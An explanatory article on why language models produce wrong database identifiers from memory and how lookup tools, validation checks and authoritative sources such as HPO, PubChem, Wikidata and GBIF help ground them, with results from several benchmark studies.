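# Grounding language models in databases to prevent made-up entity identifiers

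## Identifiers, lookup tools and the errors that matter

Grounding a language model in a database means having it look up an entity's identifier in an external record instead of producing it from memory. An identifier is a string that a database uses to name exactly one entity, such as a species, a molecule, a gene or a symptom. In Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia, Q937 is Albert Einstein. In the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for abnormalities that doctors observe in patients, HP:0001251 is ataxia, a loss of coordination.

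Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write identifiers easily but often get them wrong. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested two models from 2024 on two biomedical vocabularies. The models answered closed-book (from memory, without tools or documents) and gave the right identifier for 9 to 18 percent of the terms. The usual remedy is to give the model access to a database or local file so it can copy the identifier from there.

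### What identifiers are for

Names vary too much for software to match records by them. One clinical note has "the patient was ataxic", another has "ataxia", and a program that counts patients with the symptom must first convert both to the same string. Hier and colleagues divide that work into five steps: spot the phrase, extract the word "ataxic", choose a vocabulary, find its standard entry "Ataxia", and attach the identifier HP:0001251. Software can then match records by comparing characters, without interpreting meaning. A typing error in an ordinary word usually leaves it recognisable, but a wrong digit in an identifier produces either a string that matches no record or the identifier of something else. For example, HP:0001250, which differs from the identifier for ataxia only in its last digit, is the identifier for seizure. *From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier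 and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) uses this example for a different purpose.

An identifier is unique only within the collection that issued it. *Current state of data stewardship tools in life science* describes the organisation that manages a collection as the authority over its identifiers, and warns that separate systems may issue the same string for different things. In *Identifiers for the 21st century*, McMurry, Juty and colleagues (2017) found the number 9606 attached to a journal article in PubMed, a chemical in PubChem, a gene in another database and a biological taxon in three more. A prefix such as "HP:" removes the ambiguity, provided it is copied along with the number.

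### Aspirin in five forms

The difference between identifiers and other strings that point to the same thing is clearest in chemistry. The table uses the *Aspirin* record from PubChemLite, a subset of PubChem, the large public chemical database.

| Kind of string | Aspirin | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Common name | aspirin | everyday usage |
| Systematic name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid | naming rules that describe the structure |
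| SMILES | CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O | computed from the structure |
| InChIKey | BSYNRYMUTXBXSQ-UHFFFAOYSA-N | computed from the structure |
| PubChem number | 2244 | assigned by the database |

A SMILES string describes a molecule's atoms and bonds in a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, an equals sign for a double bond, brackets for side branches, and a matching pair of digits for the atoms that join to close a ring. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of chemistry systems built on language models, that one molecule can have several valid SMILES strings. Aspirin has at least three in use. ChEBI, a curated database of chemicals that matter in biology, writes the ring in lower case, as in CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. NCATS, a US government research centre, ends its string with C(O)=O where PubChemLite has C(=O)O. All three records have the same InChIKey,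 a fixed-length code that software computes from a molecule's structure and that databases use to match their records.

Aspirin's number, 2244, is an opaque identifier. It does not describe the molecule and cannot be calculated from it, so a person or a model can only remember it or look it up. Changing the last digit can give 2249, the number for atenolol, a drug for high blood pressure (PubChemLite, *Atenolol*). A program that looks up 2249 receives a complete record with a formula, a structure and thousands of literature references, and nothing in the record indicates a mistake. The two drugs' identifiers also differ by one digit in ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules and the proteins they act on, where aspirin is CHEMBL25 and atenolol is CHEMBL24.

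Identifiers are deliberately opaque. McMurry and colleagues advise database providers to keep meaning out of them, because scientific understanding changes and a meaningful string can become false. For example, researchers first identified many human genes through an associated disease, and only later separated a gene's name from its function. This advice suits databases, but opaque identifiers are hard to produce from memory. Genetics uses both kinds of code. Pericharla and colleagues contrast TP53, the gene symbol for "tumor protein p53", with HGNC:11998, the opaque identifier of the same gene. A reader who knows the gene's name could guess the symbol but not the number.

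Names, by contrast, are easy to remember, but a name can refer to several entities, and an entity can have many names. ChEBI lists aspirin as "acetylsalicylic acid", with "Aspirin" as a synonym. NCATS has a separate record for the sodium salt, which is heavier and has a different InChIKey, but that record's description also begins by calling the substance aspirin. A lookup for "aspirin" could reasonably return either compound, and both have genuine identifiers.

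### Knowledge graphs and SPARQL

Many systems in this field look up identifiers to put them into a database query. The database is often a knowledge graph, which stores facts as subject, relation and object, each named by an identifier. *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2025) gives the example of *The Truman Show* (subject), "nominated for" (relation) and the Academy Award for Best Supporting Actor (object). The full form of each identifier is an IRI (some papers say URI), a web-style address for an entity or property in the graph.

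SPARQL is the standard query language for knowledge graphs. Sharma and colleagues translate a question about the films that Sergei Eisenstein edited into a query of this form:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?film WHERE {
  ?film wdt:P1040 wd:Q8003 .
  ?film wdt:P31 wd:Q11424 .
}
```

A question mark precedes the unknown. The first condition matches anything whose film editor (P1040) is Eisenstein (Q8003), and the second keeps only results that are an instance of (P31) a film (Q11424). The prefixes "wd:" and "wdt:" abbreviate the start of the Wikidata addresses. The query contains neither Eisenstein's name nor the word "editor", so whoever writes it needs four opaque identifiers that can't be worked out from the language's grammar.

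If a query has the wrong number in place of Q8003, and that number belongs to another editor, it returns real films edited by the wrong person. If the number belongs to someone who never edited a film, or to nobody, the query runs without an error and returns an empty list. A correct query also returns an empty list when the graph lacks the fact. In *MetaboT*, Bekbergenova, Pradi and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in a system that turns questions about plant chemistry into SPARQL. They write that when a second version of a query also returns nothing, either the data are missing or the query still contains an error.

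### Getting an identifier from outside the model

A language model only produces text, so it reaches a database through a tool call. The model writes a function's name and input in an agreed format, and ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads before it continues. A lookup tool, which some papers call a resolver, is a function that takes a name or structure and returns an identifier. In MetaboT, one lookup tool searches Wikidata for the plant name *Tabernaemontana coffeoides* and returns Q15376858. Another takes a protein name, such as acetylcholinesterase, and returns its ChEMBL identifier. MetaboT divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. Orchestration is the logic that decides which agent or tool acts next and what input it receives.

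In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of records and places the results in the prompt before the model answers. The model does not have to use those results, which Sharma and colleagues give as the reason RAG fails to eliminate invented identifiers.

A search can compare spelling or meaning. Embedding search compares meaning. A program converts every stored entry into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then converts the query in the same way and returns the closest entries. Bekbergenova and colleagues use it to match a phrase in a question to a chemical class in a local file. Unlike exact search, it tolerates synonyms and loose wording. But some entry is always the closest, so unless the designer sets a minimum similarity, a search for a class that the file lacks still returns a real identifier for the wrong class.

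### Four kinds of error

A malformed identifier doesn't match the format its database prescribes. HPO identifiers, for example, consist of "HP:" and seven digits. McMurry and colleagues warn that spreadsheets can drop the leading zeros if they treat the digits as a number, which would turn HP:0001251 into HP:1251. SMILES strings can also be malformed, though they are descriptions and not database identifiers. Changing the second 1 in aspirin's string to a 2 leaves the ring unclosed. Li and colleagues note that such a mismatch can make chemistry software reject the string, which stops every later step but makes the error visible.

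A nonexistent identifier has the correct format but appears in no database record. AI4Curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant*, a guide for people who maintain scientific databases with AI, uses GO:9999999 as its standard example. It has the prefix and seven digits of an identifier from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what gene products do and where in the cell they do it, but the ontology has no term with that identifier.

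A misassigned identifier is a real identifier that belongs to something else, as when a model gives 2249 for aspirin. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* reports that in September 2023, ChatGPT was asked for the HPO identifier of "Vascular dilatation". It did not recognise the term and offered "Arterial dilation", HP:0012824, instead. HPO has no term called "Arterial dilation", and HP:0012824 is the identifier of "Severity".

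The last kind of error is a correct identifier in the wrong place. GPTKB, a knowledge base generated by a language model, lists three PubChem numbers for atenolol: 2162, CHEBI:2269 and DB00335. The correct number is 2249. The value 2162 is atenolol's ChemSpider number and DB00335 is its DrugBank number, so both are valid identifiers in the wrong field. (CHEBI:2269 is simply wrong, since atenolol's ChEBI number is 2904.) The same error occurs in queries, where Bekbergenova and colleagues saw models confuse InChIKey with InChIKey2D, a related but separate code in their graph. A valid code can then end up where the other belongs.

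Three simple checks catch different identifier errors. A format check compares the string with the database's pattern. An existence check looks for a record under that string in the database. A label check compares the name in the record with the name the model supplied. AI4Curation illustrates the label check with GO:0005515, which passes with the label "protein binding" and fails with "DNA binding".

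| Error | Example | Format check | Existence check | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | HP:1251 for ataxia | catches it | usually catches it | has no record to compare |
| Nonexistent | GO:9999999 | misses it | catches it | has no record to compare |
| Misassigned | 2249 for aspirin | misses it | misses it | catches it |
| Correct, wrong place | DB00335 as a PubChem number | catches it if the patterns differ | catches it if the string has no record there | catches it if it consults the right database |

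The atenolol entry shows why the bottom row is conditional. PubChem numbers contain only digits, so a format check rejects DB00335 but accepts 2162. A label check would catch 2162 too, but only if it looks the number up in PubChem rather than ChemSpider. If a query puts a valid InChIKey under the wrong property, checking the identifier alone won't reveal the error, because the string and its label are both correct. Catching this error requires a check against the graph's schema, which describes which relations may connect which kinds of thing.

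A system that copies every identifier from a database can therefore eliminate nonexistent identifiers and still attach many real ones to the wrong entity. Checking the model's name for an entity against the database label only establishes that the name and identifier belong together. If a user means ordinary aspirin and the model chooses the sodium salt, with the salt's own name and identifier, the check passes. The check can also reject a correct answer if it doesn't include synonyms, because "aspirin" differs from ChEBI's main label.

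### What makes a source authoritative

Copying an identifier from a record helps only if the record is trustworthy. GPTKB is structured like a database, but a model that copied atenolol's PubChem number from it would repeat another model's mistake. An authoritative source has curators who review entries and are accountable for them. *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research* (Manda, 2025) describes how the Gene Ontology grew through years of repeated revision, consensus building and peer review.

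It also keeps its identifiers stable. PubChem created compound record 2244 in September 2004, and the number still refers to aspirin. McMurry and colleagues say that a provider may retire a public identifier but must never delete it or give it to another entity. When curators merge two records, the old identifiers should lead to the surviving one. ChEBI lists five such secondary identifiers for aspirin, including CHEBI:2890, beside the current CHEBI:15365. A test that only compares strings would mark CHEBI:2890 as an error, although it leads to the right molecule. Splits are harder to handle because one old identifier has several successors. UniProt, the main protein database, split its entry P29358 into P68250 and P68251, so the old identifier now leads to a warning and two candidates, and someone has to choose between them.

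A version number shows which state of a changing record a reader used. UniProt raises the version when a protein's sequence changes, but not when curators only add notes. Versions also matter for local copies of a database. A copy saved last year lacks any records added since, so an existence check against it would report a new, valid identifier as nonexistent.

Even so, sources remain incomplete. Manda argues that biomedical knowledge grows faster than experts can enter it, so curated vocabularies lag behind. A failed lookup may mean that the model passed on a bad name, or that the entity is real but not yet registered. In the second case, the model should return no identifier.

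## Why language models get identifiers wrong from memory

Language models learn from text, where most database identifiers rarely appear. The average HPO term appears about 31,000 times in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, but the average HPO identifier appears only about once. Hier and colleagues, who made these counts, conclude that models fail mainly because the identifiers are so rare in their training text. A model may use a term correctly and still be unable to produce its identifier.

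### Two vocabularies tested from end to end

One test asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for the identifiers of 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 terms from the branch of the Gene Ontology that names parts of the cell. Both models got the same short prompt, which showed the required format and asked for the code alone, leaving little room to decline. An answer counted only if it matched exactly.

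| | HPO terms | Cell-component terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, correct | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, correct | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Average count of the term in PubMed Central | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average count of the identifier in PubMed Central | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Average annotations per term | 14.1 | 209.4 |
| Terms with no annotation | 40.4% | 54.4% |

An annotation here is a curated record that links a term to a disease (in HPO) or to a protein (in the Gene Ontology). HPO terms appear in print almost eight times as often as cell-component terms, yet both models did only about half as well on the HPO terms. However, the identifiers for cell components appear nine times as often as those for HPO terms.

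Hier and colleagues then compared nine possible predictors of a correct answer. Four measured use: how often the term appears in print, how often its identifier does, how many annotations the term has, and whether it has any. The other five were the term's length, two features of its position in the hierarchy, and two features of the identifier's digits. The identifier's frequency in print and the number of annotations were among the strongest predictors, while length and position contributed little. For terms without annotations, accuracy fell to 0.3 percent in HPO and 0.4 percent among the cell components.

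The models' success rate on the remaining terms, those with at least one annotation, can be calculated from those two figures. It was about 15 percent in HPO and between 36 and 39 percent for cell components. So having at least one annotation is nearly necessary for a correct answer, but far from sufficient.

The logistic regression, a statistical model that combined the nine predictors to estimate each term's chance of success, had the same limit. It classified 93 to 95 percent of HPO terms correctly, but always predicting failure would have been correct for about 91 percent. It identified only 39 to 48 percent of the successes. It was much better at ranking terms. Given one term that the language model got right and one that it got wrong, the regression assigned the higher chance to the first about 95 percent of the time.

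These findings are correlational, and counts in PubMed Central are only a proxy for the models' training text, which researchers can't inspect. But tests of very common identifiers support the same conclusion. In *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025) asked older models for the Wikidata identifiers of 200 of its most common entities. GPT-4 got 29 of the 39 most popular right and 78 of the other 161. It also got the identifiers of 81 of 100 common properties right, while Llama 3 70B got 38. Wikidata identifiers are as opaque as those in HPO, so a model can memorise opaque strings if they appear often enough in its training text.

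An entity's fame alone does not seem to be enough for a model to recall facts about it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that prominence makes an entity's name much easier for models to recall, but its founding year only slightly easier. This fits the hypothesis that models learn a fact only when that fact itself is mentioned often enough. If so, thousands of articles about ataxia would not help a model learn its identifier, HP:0001251, unless they included it.

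### The leading-zero effect

Hier and colleagues unexpectedly found that HPO terms whose seven-digit identifiers begin with 000, as in HP:0001251, were more likely to get a correct answer, even after the regression accounted for how much each term is used. About a third of HPO identifiers have this form.

Their tentative explanation is tokenisation, the step that cuts text into the short chunks, or tokens, that a model reads and writes. An identifier may be easier to learn if the cuts fall in a regular pattern. However, 16 percent of the cell-component identifiers also begin with 000 and have seven digits, and the effect there was negligible, so tokenisation alone can't explain the effect. Low numbers may also belong to older, better-known terms whose exposure the counts only partly capture, but nobody has tested this.

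The leading zeros also affect which kind of error is more likely. Three leading zeros leave four free digits, or 10,000 possible strings, and about 6,500 of those are real HPO identifiers. If a model guesses evenly within that range, a wrong answer is more likely to be a real identifier for another term, which an existence check would accept, than a nonexistent one. If it guesses evenly across all seven digits, a nonexistent identifier is more likely, because there are ten million possible strings and fewer than 20,000 terms. Exact-match scoring counts both errors as the same failure, so the 9 to 18 percent figure doesn't show which is more common.

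### Mapping metabolites between databases

More recent models did even worse on a harder test. *MetaBench* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 25 models on metabolomics, the study of the small molecules that living things make and use. One of its five tasks was to translate identifiers between KEGG (a database that organises molecules by biochemical pathway), the Human Metabolome Database (HMDB) and ChEBI. Some questions gave a name instead and asked for an identifier. The researchers sampled 1,000 pairs from a table of 130,005 entries and again required an exact match. The models had no tools and ran with "thinking" modes, in which a model writes out reasoning before it answers, switched off.

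Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, with 0.87 percent of its answers correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 percent and GPT-5 scored 0.47 percent. Larger models were hardly better than small ones, although they did much better on multiple-choice questions about the same field.

| Model family | Size, smallest to largest (parameters) | Multiple-choice questions | Identifier mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 13.6% to 55.8% | 0.20% to 0.70% |
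| Llama 3 | 1 billion to 70 billion | 12.4% to 57.5% | 0.37% to 0.63% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion to 32 billion | 32.0% to 56.4% | 0.27% to 0.33% |

Gemma's identifier score more than tripled with a model a hundred times as large, but the gain was only five correct answers per thousand.

These scores don't show that models became worse between the two studies. HPO and the cell-component vocabulary contain many terms that researchers use often, whereas a sample from 130,005 entries will include many obscure ones. For example, the task's instructions include a lipid called TG(15:0/i-20:0/a-17:0)[rac]. Many of the questions also contain no name.

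Lu and colleagues asked 11 models, "What is the KEGG ID for HMDB0004148?" The correct answer is C13691, but all 11 were wrong, with answers such as C00092 and C02500. Both have KEGG's format, a C followed by five digits, so a format check would accept them. Neither the HMDB number nor the KEGG number indicates which substance it refers to. To answer from memory, a model must therefore have learned either this exact pair or both the substance that the HMDB number refers to and that substance's KEGG number.

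The first step of that longer route, from identifier to name, is especially hard. Pericharla and colleagues tested models in both directions and found that GPT-4o produced the right identifier for 33.3 percent of a sample of Gene Ontology terms, but the right term for only 17.0 percent of the identifiers. For HPO, the figures were 8.8 percent and zero. They suggest this is because articles usually give the name before the identifier, and models learn to predict what comes next. Wording also matters in questions about molecules, and *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) examines the gap between questions that use a molecule's name and questions that use its SMILES string.

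When Lu and colleagues gave five models web search, all five answered C13691, but they were much less accurate over the whole task, scoring 20.3, 27.8, 32.9, 38.0 and 40.9 percent. GPT-5 had the highest score, up from 0.47 percent without search, but still got 59 percent of the identifiers wrong.

A web search is also a weaker aid than a lookup tool, because the model must still find a page that contains both identifiers and copy the correct string from it. The result shows that outside information helps a great deal, but tools that query the databases directly could help even more.

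### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Lu and colleagues measured the scores, the effect of size and the effect of search. They did not measure why the models fail. They propose several possible causes:

- Metabolite identifiers are rare in training text and often appear only in supplementary tables.
- Tokenisation breaks the strings up, for example HMDB0004148 into "HMD", "B000" and "4148".
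- Training rewards a plausible next token, which favours a convincing wrong identifier.
- Databases change after a model has learned from them.
- Names are ambiguous, because of synonyms, salts and molecules that differ only in the arrangement of their atoms.

Rarity is the best-supported explanation, because models recall identifiers from HPO, the Gene Ontology and Wikidata more successfully when those identifiers are more frequent. Pericharla and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bombieri and colleagues, which found that accuracy on the Gene Ontology, the anatomy vocabulary Uberon and the ICD-10 disease codes was higher when a concept and its identifier appeared together more often on the web.

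The evidence that tokenisation causes these errors is weaker. It rests mostly on the leading-zero effect, which did not carry over to the Gene Ontology. GPT-4 also got 81 Wikidata properties right, which shows that a model can reproduce common codes exactly. Tokenisation may slow memorisation without preventing it.

Ambiguous names can't explain why the models failed on over 99 percent of questions. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of 11 biochemical databases in which 1.7 percent of names in HMDB, 13.3 percent in KEGG and 14.8 percent in ChEBI had more than one identifier. But ambiguity could well explain some of the errors that remained with web search, when a model had found a relevant page and still had to choose among similar compounds.

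Rarity also lowers accuracy on ordinary facts, but much less. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which scores longer texts about rivers, disasters and cars, GPT-5's factual accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for well-known entities and from 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones. The drop is probably smaller because models can draw on related knowledge when they describe something. A model that has read about many rivers can write something true about an obscure one, but knowing the identifiers of other metabolites doesn't help it recall C13691.

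In their discussion, Lu and colleagues go further and call the failure a fundamental limitation rather than a result of scarce data. Their results don't establish that, because they show only that larger models trained on ordinary text do no better, not whether training on the missing pairs would help.

### What fine-tuning can teach

Pericharla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on pairs of a term and its identifier. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The pairs came from three vocabularies, HPO, the Gene Ontology and the official list of human genes. The gene list was the most informative because it gives every gene both a meaningful symbol and an opaque number.

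For each vocabulary, they chose 600 pairs for training and withheld another 600. Both sets ranged from common to rare identifiers but excluded those that never appear in the literature. They wrote each training pair as five differently worded questions and trained the model on the full set 20 times, so each pair appeared up to 100 times. Afterwards, they counted the answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

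| Task | Correct before, training pairs | Became correct, training pairs | Became correct, withheld pairs | Became wrong, withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to identifier | 0.5% | 20.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gene Ontology term to identifier | 1.0% | 42.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gene name to HGNC number | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gene name to gene symbol | 79.5% | 19.5% | 8.2% | 4.3% |

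The model memorised some of the opaque identifiers it trained on, but learned almost nothing that it could use for the others. On withheld Gene Ontology terms, it lost slightly more correct answers than it gained. One would expect this of arbitrary codes, since learning that ataxia is HP:0001251 gives no clue that tremor is HP:0001337. An October 2025 preprint by Pericharla and colleagues reported the same outcome on a much larger set of unseen terms, though with only 200 training pairs per vocabulary. Of roughly 18,600 HPO terms, 0.3 percent became correct.

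Even on the training pairs, fine-tuning worked best for identifiers that the model had probably seen before, and least well for the rare ones, where help is most needed. The HPO identifiers that the model learned appeared in PubMed Central 2.5 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for those it still got wrong. For the Gene Ontology, the averages were 15.0 and 3.1.

For gene symbols, by contrast, accuracy on withheld pairs rose from 83.5 to 87.4 percent when going from name to symbol, and from 48.9 to 69.9 percent when going from symbol to name. Pericharla and colleagues attribute this to lexicalisation, meaning that a symbol such as TP53 works like a word and carries some of the meaning of its name. They also found that, in the untrained model's numerical representations, gene names lay closer to their own symbols than to other symbols, whereas names and opaque identifiers showed no such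 link.

Meaningful symbols are also far more common, which complicates this explanation. On average, a gene symbol in the sample appeared about 9,300 times in PubMed Central, and an HGNC number appeared once. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave the right symbol for 98.7 percent of genes and the right number for 8.5 percent, and either meaning or frequency could explain the gap. The model may have improved on withheld symbols because it inferred them from gene names, or because fine-tuning made it easier to retrieve symbols it had already learned. Pericharla and colleagues accept that meaning and frequency interact, and they describe the difference in the numerical representations as modest.

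Readable codes from small public vocabularies seem easy to memorise. Li, Dhal and colleagues (2026) found in *MetaHarmonizer* that three of five models could reproduce 80 to 100 percent of the field names in a public cancer-data schema without seeing it. Those names, such as "vital_status", describe what the fields contain.

Fine-tuning could in principle cover an entire vocabulary, but a designer would have to include every pair, repeat the work as the database changed, and accept a success rate below half even on the training pairs. Pericharla and colleagues used a single small model and one training method, so a larger model might memorise more. They consider retrieval and lookup more reliable and do not propose fine-tuning as a replacement for either. They say practical use requires accuracy close to 100 percent.

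### Models released in 2026

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to measure how well models released that year can give database identifiers for names from memory. The scores above are for models from 2025 and earlier, so current models may recall more.

The nearest evidence comes from medical billing. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models read hospital discharge summaries and assign codes from ICD-10-CM, the US classification of diagnoses, which has more than 70,000 codes. Three models did the task once from memory and once with tools that search the official reference material. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of submitted codes that are correct with the share of correct codes the model found.

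| Model | Rare codes, memory | Rare codes, tools | Common codes, memory | Common codes, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.182 | 0.354 | 0.498 | 0.577 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.153 | 0.281 | 0.566 | 0.546 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.134 | 0.304 | 0.513 | 0.554 |

From memory, all three models again did much worse on rare codes. Tools roughly doubled their scores on rare codes but changed their scores on common codes much less. These figures don't measure recall alone, because a model must first decide which conditions in a long document need a code, and it can get that wrong without forgetting any identifier. ICD codes are also only partly opaque, since their first letter indicates a chapter, such as S or T for injuries and poisoning.

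The tools in this experiment rejected any code that an earlier search had not returned, which ruled out nonexistent codes. Even so, only 36 to 56 percent of the submitted codes were correct, depending on the model. Yock and colleagues found that the model had looked up and checked most of the wrong codes but submitted them anyway. These were real codes for conditions that the hospital's coders had not recorded.

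Newer models still have more trouble recalling ordinary facts about obscure entities than about popular ones. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4's recall of facts about Wikidata entities was 0.47 for the most popular group and 0.34 for the other two. Rarity therefore probably affects how well newer models recall identifiers too.

Some developers already assume that language models haven't reliably memorized identifiers. To build *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, researchers had a language model extract diagnoses and findings from medical exam questions. They discarded every identifier the model proposed for SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, and matched laboratory findings to standard codes without a language model.

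## Looking up species, genes and drug targets in public databases

To look up an entity by name, a system extracts the name from the question, decides what type of thing it refers to, queries a suitable database, ranks the records that come back, and returns one identifier or none. MetaboT, the plant-chemistry system of Bekbergenova and colleagues, follows these steps for the question "What bioactive compounds are found in Tabernaemontana coffeoides?" A language model extracts the plant's name and classifies it as a taxon (a named group of organisms such as a species, genus or family). It then passes the name to a tool, TaxonResolver, which sends a SPARQL query to Wikidata and returns the identifier Q15376858.

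Wikidata stores scientific names under property P225, which *Chemical Compounds and Their Links to Taxa on Wikidata* (2025) uses in its example queries. A minimal query for the plant would be:

```
SELECT ?taxon WHERE {
  ?taxon wdt:P225 "Tabernaemontana coffeoides" .
}
```

This query finds nothing if the name differs from Wikidata's by a single letter.

TargetResolver does the same job for biological targets, the proteins or organisms on which researchers test a compound. It sends the target's name to ChEMBL's API, which lets programs query the database, and turns the identifier in the reply into an IRI. If there is a match, the agent that called the tool compares it with the context of the question. If there isn't, the tool suggests refining the name.

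### Deciding what the name refers to

*Leishmania donovani*, a parasite that causes a serious human disease, has a Wikidata entry as a species. It is also a ChEMBL target, because laboratories test whether compounds kill it or slow its growth. Bekbergenova and colleagues use it in a question about which lab extracts inhibited the parasite by more than 50 percent.

The words "inhibition" and "against" show that the parasite is a target here, which its name alone does not, so MetaboT calls TargetResolver. TaxonResolver would have returned a real identifier with the right name, which would have passed both an existence check and a label check. But the query needs the target the extracts were tested on, which has a ChEMBL identifier in MetaboT's graph. The model has to decide the type before the lookup because nothing in the returned record would reveal the mistake. Bekbergenova and colleagues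 report that models sometimes call TaxonResolver for questions about targets.

### Spelling variants, synonyms and revised names

Scientific plant names have no fixed spelling, according to the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh. The naming rules let botanists correct errors and change a word's ending to agree with the gender of the genus.

A wrongly capitalised species name can make a database search fail. In *Exploring a Large Language Model for Transforming Taxonomic Data into OWL*, Soares, Saraiva and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4 look up species in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international network that collects biodiversity records. They copied three fish names from a Brazilian agricultural vocabulary that wrongly capitalised the second word, as in *Prochilodus Cearensis*. GBIF returned no matches, but found all three fish once the second word was in lower case.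 When the researchers later repeated the error with *Colossoma Mitrei*, ChatGPT corrected it before sending the query. They interpret this as learning from experience. A simpler explanation is that the earlier correction was still in the conversation. If so, the error might return in a new conversation.

The usual remedy for misspellings is fuzzy matching, which accepts small differences in spelling. GBIF first collects candidates with similar names, ignoring the author (the scientist who described the species) because people write author names in many ways. It then scores each candidate on its classification, author, status and rank. The reply includes a confidence score and labels the match as exact or fuzzy, so a tool can accept exact matches and ask the user to confirm the others.

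Synonyms need a different fix, because the old and new names may look nothing alike. Five of the 14 animal names that Soares and colleagues looked up were outdated. *Prochilodus scrofa*, for example, is now *Prochilodus lineatus*. GBIF marks names as accepted or as synonyms, and ChatGPT used these labels to find the current names. The current name can cover more animals than the old one. For example, looking up *Capra hircus*, the domestic goat, led to *Capra aegagrus*, which also includes wild goats.

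Name-verification services do this for many names at once. The blog post *PlantMetWiki* recommends one of them, GNverifier, and describes using it to translate species names into identifiers for a database of plant pathways.

Genes have synonyms too, so a gene lookup should search aliases as well as the official symbol. For example, NPCDR, a database of drugs and natural products, lists YT, N-ACHE and ARACHE as other names for ACHE, the gene for acetylcholinesterase.

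Revisions can also change the identifiers. According to GBIF's *Taxonomy interpretation*, the organisation now supports two taxonomies. The shrub *Acacia acuminata* has the identifier 2979180 in the older one and BSJCX in the newer one. GBIF has stopped updating the older taxonomy, but its API still uses it by default. A tool that stores a GBIF identifier should therefore also store which taxonomy it came from.

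### One name for several entities

*Oenanthe* is both a genus of birds and a genus of plants. Both names are valid because separate codes govern the names of animals and plants. *Homonyms in Organism Names*, a discussion on the nature-recording site iNaturalist, lists several such pairs. One user reports that typing *Diplotaxis*, which is both a plant genus and a beetle genus, always seems to bring up the plant, so anyone who has found the beetle must enter "scarab" first.

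A lookup tool can do the same by sending some classification with the name. GBIF's example query for *Oenanthe* specifies the plant kingdom, the rank of genus and the author. The kingdom is especially useful because GBIF's scoring penalises a mismatch between plants and animals more than one at a lower level.

If two candidates score equally, GBIF returns neither as its main match. A user who searched for Apidae, the family that includes honeybees, got the match type "NONE" with a confidence of 100 and a note about multiple equal matches (*GBIF API*). In *How to handle microbial domains in COL XR*, another user got no result for "Bacteria" because a genus has the same name. Adding the rank "domain" solved the problem. An agent could also request a more detailed reply that lists the candidates, then compare them with the question or show them to the user.

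Common names are even less precise. Teich, Escobari and Rehbein (2026), in *Utilizing large language models to construct a dataset of Württemberg's 19th-century fauna*, warn that a GBIF text search for "Bär", German for "bear", can return species described by the botanist Johannes Bär. They avoided this by searching a downloaded list of German species names.

A common name can also cover many species. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a test of how well AI models recognise organisms in images, assigns such a name to the smallest group that contains all the species it was used for, so "orb weavers" maps to the spider family Araneidae. A family identifier is less specific than a species identifier, but picking one species at random would usually be wrong.

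The same protein name often covers versions from several species. ZINC, a database of compounds for drug discovery, lists separate ChEMBL identifiers for acetylcholinesterase from humans (CHEMBL220), cattle (CHEMBL4768), electric eels (CHEMBL4078) and rats (CHEMBL3199). All four are correct answers to a search for the protein's name.

Choosing the wrong species is hard to notice because it still leads to plenty of data. BindingDB's *Compile Data Set for Download or QSAR* returns 9,793 measurements of how strongly compounds bind to or inhibit the human enzyme. BindingDB returns 8,381 for the electric eel enzyme. Even the human set includes a measurement that describes the enzyme's origin as unknown. Bekbergenova and colleagues give no rule for how TargetResolver chooses among species. A safer tool would take the species as a second input and ask the user for it when the question doesn't mention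 one.

### Invented microbes and empty results

Language models often treat a name as real when it isn't. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, gave each of 57 models 200 invented microbe names, with 50 of each kind:

- pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field"
- made-up Latin, such as *Solispira lumina*
- a real genus with an invented second word, such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*
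- an invented genus with a real second word, such as *Temporibacter coli*

The models had no tools. The prompt asked them to rate the available knowledge about each species as limited, moderate or extensive, and to answer "NA" if the species wasn't real or they had no information about it. In 33.6 percent of the 11,399 answers, the model gave a rating, treating the name as real. This share ranged from 0.5 percent for GPT-5 nano to 92 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. It was 2.5 percent for GPT-5 and 4 percent for Grok 4.

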